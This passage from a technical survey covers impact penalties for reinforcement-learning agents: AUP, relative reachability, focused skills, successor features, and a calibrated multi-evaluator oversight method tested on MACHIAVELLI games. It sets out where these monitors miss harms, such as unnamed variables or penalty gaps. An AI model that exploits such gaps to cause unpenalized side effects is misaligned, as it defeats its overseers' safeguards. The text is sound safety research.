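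The main obstacle is the number of state pairs to cover, since a level with a billion states has $10^{18}$ of them. Before anyone had tried AUP in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that AUP and relative reachability both needed more research before they could be used in large, changing environments. Turner's team later called preserving reachability not remotely viable there, and they knew of another team that had found even append-still-easy far too hard.

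Krakovna and colleagues' network avoids the table of pairs by estimating the value of any state for any goal. But in levels with two boxes, about a quarter of the side effects remained, and in levels with three, about a third did. These levels were far smaller than SafeLife's. The network's goals also came from a store of 100 states that the agent had already encountered, so states that the agent rarely visits get little protection.

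Even an exact version would give every state equal weight, so it could not distinguish the losses that matter from those that don't. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which future tasks are likely. If the agent identifies states by an encoder's output, two states with the same output count as a single goal, so the encoder's gaps reappear.

It is also unclear how much the extra goals helped in the gridworlds. In Turner's comparison, relative reachability did worse than AUP, failing Correction and Offset. He attributes this to how it made the comparison with inaction and to the fact that it ignored gains, and he argues that it would have passed all five levels with AUP's choices on both points. On levels that small, thirty random rewards seem to protect the same things as a goal for every state.

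### Goals from related tasks

A designer could choose a few rewards that are likely to matter instead of trying to cover everything. Turner suggests training an agent first to handle vases, next to clean, and then to make widgets with the factory's equipment. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, the Q-functions it learned for the earlier ones become its auxiliary set. The penalty would then cover changing vases, making messes and interfering with equipment, without anyone having to list individual accidents.

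Suppose the cleaning reward is 1 for each step on which the floor is clean, and $\gamma = 0.97$. A clean floor that stays clean is worth 33.3. A spill that takes twenty steps to clean up lowers this to about 18.1, and a stain that never comes out lowers it to zero. The value therefore changes by 15.2 for the spill and 33.3 for the stain. If neither affects vases or widgets, averaging over the three tasks gives penalties of 5.1 and 11.1. The value of a random reward based on the brightness of the camera image might barely change in either case.

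The agent could need little extra training, because it learns the Q-functions during training it needed anyway. But the Q-functions have to remain accurate in the new job, and a more ambitious task may put the agent in situations it never encountered while cleaning.

Turner offers this as speculation and reports no experiment. The closest evidence is the SafeLife control that used the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward, and its result is discouraging. Earlier tasks would help only if they depended on the things at risk. Tasks involving vases, cleaning and widgets would still not cover the wiring behind the wall, and adding a hundred more would not help if none of them needed that wiring.

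### A penalty on every named variable

If a program already stores the world as a list of variables, a designer can penalize changes to all of them except the ones the agent is supposed to change. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, used this idea to train *skills*, short learned behaviors that an agent can later combine. Each skill has one target variable, such as the number of berries collected. The agent earns reward for controlling that variable and loses reward for every other variable that ends up different from where it started. Scaling the penalty by each variable's range limits how much reward the agent can lose for changing any one variable.

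The agent then learned its task by choosing among the finished skills. The task reward contained no penalty, so any protection had to come from the skills. In ForageWorld, the agent collects two kinds of resource and can trample three delicate plants on the way. In MudWorld, it has to cross mud to reach treasure, and it leaves dirty footprints until it washes in a puddle.

Colaço Carr and colleagues gave the agents a reward that ignored the plants and the footprints, then checked whether the agents had still spared the plants and limited the footprints. In both worlds, only the agents with focused skills did well on the full objective. Without the penalty, agents could not complete the MudWorld task even with a reward for limiting the footprints. Stronger penalties generally helped, though performance dropped slightly at the highest settings.

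They also compared their method with an earlier one that discourages skills from having different effects on the variables they don't target. They point out that a robot arm could meet this requirement by knocking over a cup of coffee in every skill, because no one could then tell from the cup which skill the arm had used. In their experiments, the earlier method's skills trampled plants near the resources. A penalty based on how actions differ from one another can therefore miss a harm that they all cause.

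The method mainly requires someone to name the variables. It protects the plants in ForageWorld because the designers gave each plant its own variable. The MudWorld agent observes only the number of muddy cells, so its variables would not change if it cleaned a doormat and dirtied a bed. This coverage gap differs from others only in that a designer can find it by reading the list of variables.

The comparison with the starting state is another difficulty. In both worlds, the plants, resources and mud change only when the agent acts. In a world with SafeLife's spawners or other people, the agent would also lose reward for changes it didn't cause, which is the problem that ruined the state-change penalty on append-spawn. Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds, but they expect it to scale because the skill-learning algorithms it builds on do.

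### Values for any reward at once

Auxiliary sets are small partly because each new reward needs its own Q-function, which took a million training steps to learn in SafeLife. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* could remove the need to train for each reward. Its methods train once, without a task, and can then estimate values for any reward that is a weighted sum of certain features.

In a method called successor features, the network learns to predict the expected discounted total of each state feature after an action, under some policy. Let $\phi(s)$ be the features of state $s$, and let $\psi(s,a)$ be their predicted totals after action $a$. If the reward is the weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$, its Q-value under that policy is $w\cdot\psi(s,a)$. Computing the Q-value for a new reward then takes one multiplication per feature, so an auxiliary set could contain thousands of rewards, or new ones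 at every step.

For a fixed policy, a designer could compute the penalty without sampling rewards. Let $\Delta\psi = \psi(s,a)-\psi(s,\varnothing)$ be the difference the action makes to the feature totals. The largest change in Q-value under any weights of length 1 is the length of $\Delta\psi$, which the penalty could use directly.

Suppose an action changes each of 64 feature totals by $\delta$. The length of $\Delta\psi$ is $8\delta$ whether all the totals rise or half of them fall, but total reward under random weights between 0 and 1 changes far less in the second case. Using the length therefore prevents gains from cancelling losses and irrelevant rewards from diluting relevant ones. Attainable utility is harder to cover this way because each reward has its own best policy. Zero-shot methods learn a family of policies for different rewards, and a designer would have to search that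 family for the rewards whose attainable utility changes most.

The main danger is inaccurate values. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) tests these methods under realistic conditions, with small or repetitive datasets and incomplete observations. Forward-backward representations, a leading method, overestimated the value of actions missing from the data. The predicted values rose as the data became scarcer and poorer, although the resulting agents performed badly. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data for a simple maze. The standard method reached neither of two goals, while a more conservative version, trained to assign low values to unfamiliar actions, reached both. Noisy observations caused other errors because the method misidentified the current state or task.

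An impact penalty would be especially sensitive to such errors. Harmful actions are often missing from the data because people avoid collecting examples of them. If the network overestimates what the agent can still achieve after such an action, the penalty may not reflect the lost ability. Jeen's conservative version might err in the other direction and penalize actions just because they are unfamiliar. That would be safer, but it could stop the agent from doing anything new. Jeen tested how well agents perform tasks, not whether they avoid side effects, so it is unclear which error would dominate.

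Accurate values would not close the gap in the features. If no feature depends on the jig, now or later, $\Delta\psi$ is the same whether or not the robot breaks the jig.

### Scores from several evaluators

The most recent approach gives up Q-values altogether. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati let any numerical score serve as an auxiliary measure, such as a language model's rating of how honest an action is. They call the method Calibrated Collective Oversight. In each state $s$, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One option is always a baseline action $a_0$ that the designers consider safe. Several evaluators then score every option, and the penalty is the total difference from the baseline's scores:

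$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i}\left|\,q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|.$$

The system picks the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$. Because the scores are summed, not averaged, adding an evaluator can never lower an action's penalty.

The designers choose a target rate of harm $\alpha$ instead of setting the weight $\lambda$ directly. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts $\lambda$ by $\eta(\ell-\alpha)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so it becomes more cautious after harmful actions and gradually less cautious after harmless ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over time then settles at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

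The proof depends on coverage, the assumption that every departure from the baseline incurs some penalty, however small. Under that assumption, some finite $\lambda$ is large enough to make the system choose the baseline everywhere, and the baseline causes no loss.

They also derive a bound that needs a penalty only on harmful actions. Let $B$ be the most utility that any action offers over the baseline, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A harmful action's advantage over the baseline is then at most $B-\lambda\kappa$, which is zero or less once

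$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{B}{\kappa}.$$

For example, if $B = 2$ and every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, a weight of 4 is enough. If the smallest penalty is 0.01, the weight has to be 200. If $\kappa = 0$, the bound gives no finite weight, as in the wiring problem. If the evaluators' errors add up to at most $\sigma$, they can reduce $\kappa$ by up to $2\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the penalty of 0.5 could shrink to 0.1, and the required weight could rise from 4 to 20.

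The smallest penalty among the planted harms is a rough estimate of $\kappa$. It can be too high but not too low, because a harm that was not planted may have a smaller penalty.

The automatic adjustment works poorly if a gap exists. Suppose a harmful action is always available, carries no penalty, and is more useful than any other unpenalized action. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each harm with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09, so a hundred of them raise it by 9. The system increasingly avoids penalized actions, while the harm continues. Designers could use this pattern as an alarm, because if $\lambda$ keeps climbing and the losses don't fall, the evaluators are probably missing something.

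Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text-based adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available choice for its usefulness in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same choices for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the choice with the fewest violations. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps:

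| Target | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were close to the targets. In the first game, the 15% target did not reduce reward, but in the second, even the loosest target reduced it by about a fifth. At the 10% target, the highest $\lambda$ in a run averaged 0.57 in one game and 0.76 in the other, so $\lambda$ showed no sign of the runaway growth that a complete gap would cause. In a separate coding experiment, weaker evaluators also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

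These results are good evidence that the adjustment works when the evaluators check for roughly the right things. But the five evaluators' subjects overlap heavily with the benchmark's list of violations, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle a harm nobody had named.

A gridworld experiment compared the method with AUP. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons, and did harm by stepping on an occupied cell. Both methods used exact Q-values and the same eight auxiliary rewards, one for each species. AUP had a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.2. Both methods caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjustable version earned slightly more reward, 70 against 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

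The seasonal results are less one-sided. Over 70 steps in summer, when animals were plentiful, the adjustable version harmed 61 animals and AUP harmed 88. In winter, the adjustable version harmed 55 and AUP harmed 19, because the adjustable version acted less cautiously when harm was less likely. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. Whether they are right depends on the loss, which counted steps that caused harm rather than animals harmed. Every species at risk had its own auxiliary reward, so the experiment compares two ways of setting $\lambda$ when coverage is already complete.

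Unlike AUP, the method also needs a person or system to recognize harm after each action. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings this information arrives late, rarely or from a fallible judge. They add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since the weight rises only after the harm has happened.
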